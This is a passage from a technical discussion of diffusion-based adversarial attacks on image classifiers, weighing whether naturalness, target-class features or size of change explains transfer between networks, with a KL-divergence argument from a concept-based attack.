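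The settings probably made this worse. For ResNet-50, guidance started at a strength of 50 and rose by 15 after each failed attempt. For ViT-H, it started at 100 and rose by 50, so a fifth attempt would use 300, compared with 110 for ResNet-50. In Collins and colleagues' test of guidance strength, doubling it from 100 to 200 for ViT-H raised the average error rate on the other eight networks from 45% to 77%, while the Inception Score fell from 3.9 to 2.9. The test used only 50 images per setting, but the increase in error rate is too large to be chance.

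Attacks can also transfer well with less damage to the image. With similar targets, images made with ViT-H have a much better FID and still cause errors 66% of the time. For the other two surrogates, similar targets improve both transfer and image quality. Similar classes are also easier to confuse, however, so these results don't establish that naturalness helps transfer.

### Naturalness, target features or size of change

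The size of the change explains many misclassifications, but what an attack changes evidently matters too. Both versions of APA caused more errors than ACA while staying closer to the photographs.

Large changes also don't have to make an image less natural. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) build on the earlier idea of multiplying two distributions, one for closeness to a given image and one for images that a classifier assigns to the target. They replace the single image with a *concept*, such as one particular corgi. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL on a handful of photographs to generate the same dog in many poses and places, then look for pictures of it that the classifier assigns to the target.

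They prove that this brings the two distributions closer together. Let $p$ be the distribution of images that the classifier assigns to the target, and let $q(x) \propto e^{-\beta D(x,\mu)}$ describe the concept, where $D$ is the distance from its centre $\mu$ and a small $\beta$ means more variety. Differentiating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D].$$

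Images assigned to the target normally lie further from the corgi than other pictures of the corgi do, so the derivative is positive, and more variety brings the distributions closer. Zhang and colleagues report that this increases targeted success. A corgi on a beach can differ from the first photograph in nearly every pixel without looking altered, so an image can be far from the photograph but close to the manifold. However, the proof covers only one known classifier and doesn't show whether a second one would also assign the images to the target.

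Naturalness by itself explains little about transfer between classifiers. Plain guidance with random targets has an FID of 48.9, the best of the ResNet-50 attacks that Collins and colleagues scored, yet it barely raises other networks' error rates. The manifold argument could still hold if these images are only near the manifold, and purification results suggest they are. In that case, however, neither looking natural nor scoring well on FID indicates that an attack will transfer. Transfer depends more on whether the change consists of features that other classifiers also use.

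Targeted attacks most likely transfer because they add features of the target class to the image. Zhu and colleagues' attack and Dual-Flow both add such features within a pixel limit, and the results are not natural photographs. NatADiff's boundary guidance also adds them, but it accounts for only part of that attack's gain. Damage to the image, by contrast, seems to cause errors of every kind. When NatADiff used a vision transformer as the surrogate instead of ResNet-50, the damaged images caused more errors on Inception-v3 but were classified as the target less often.
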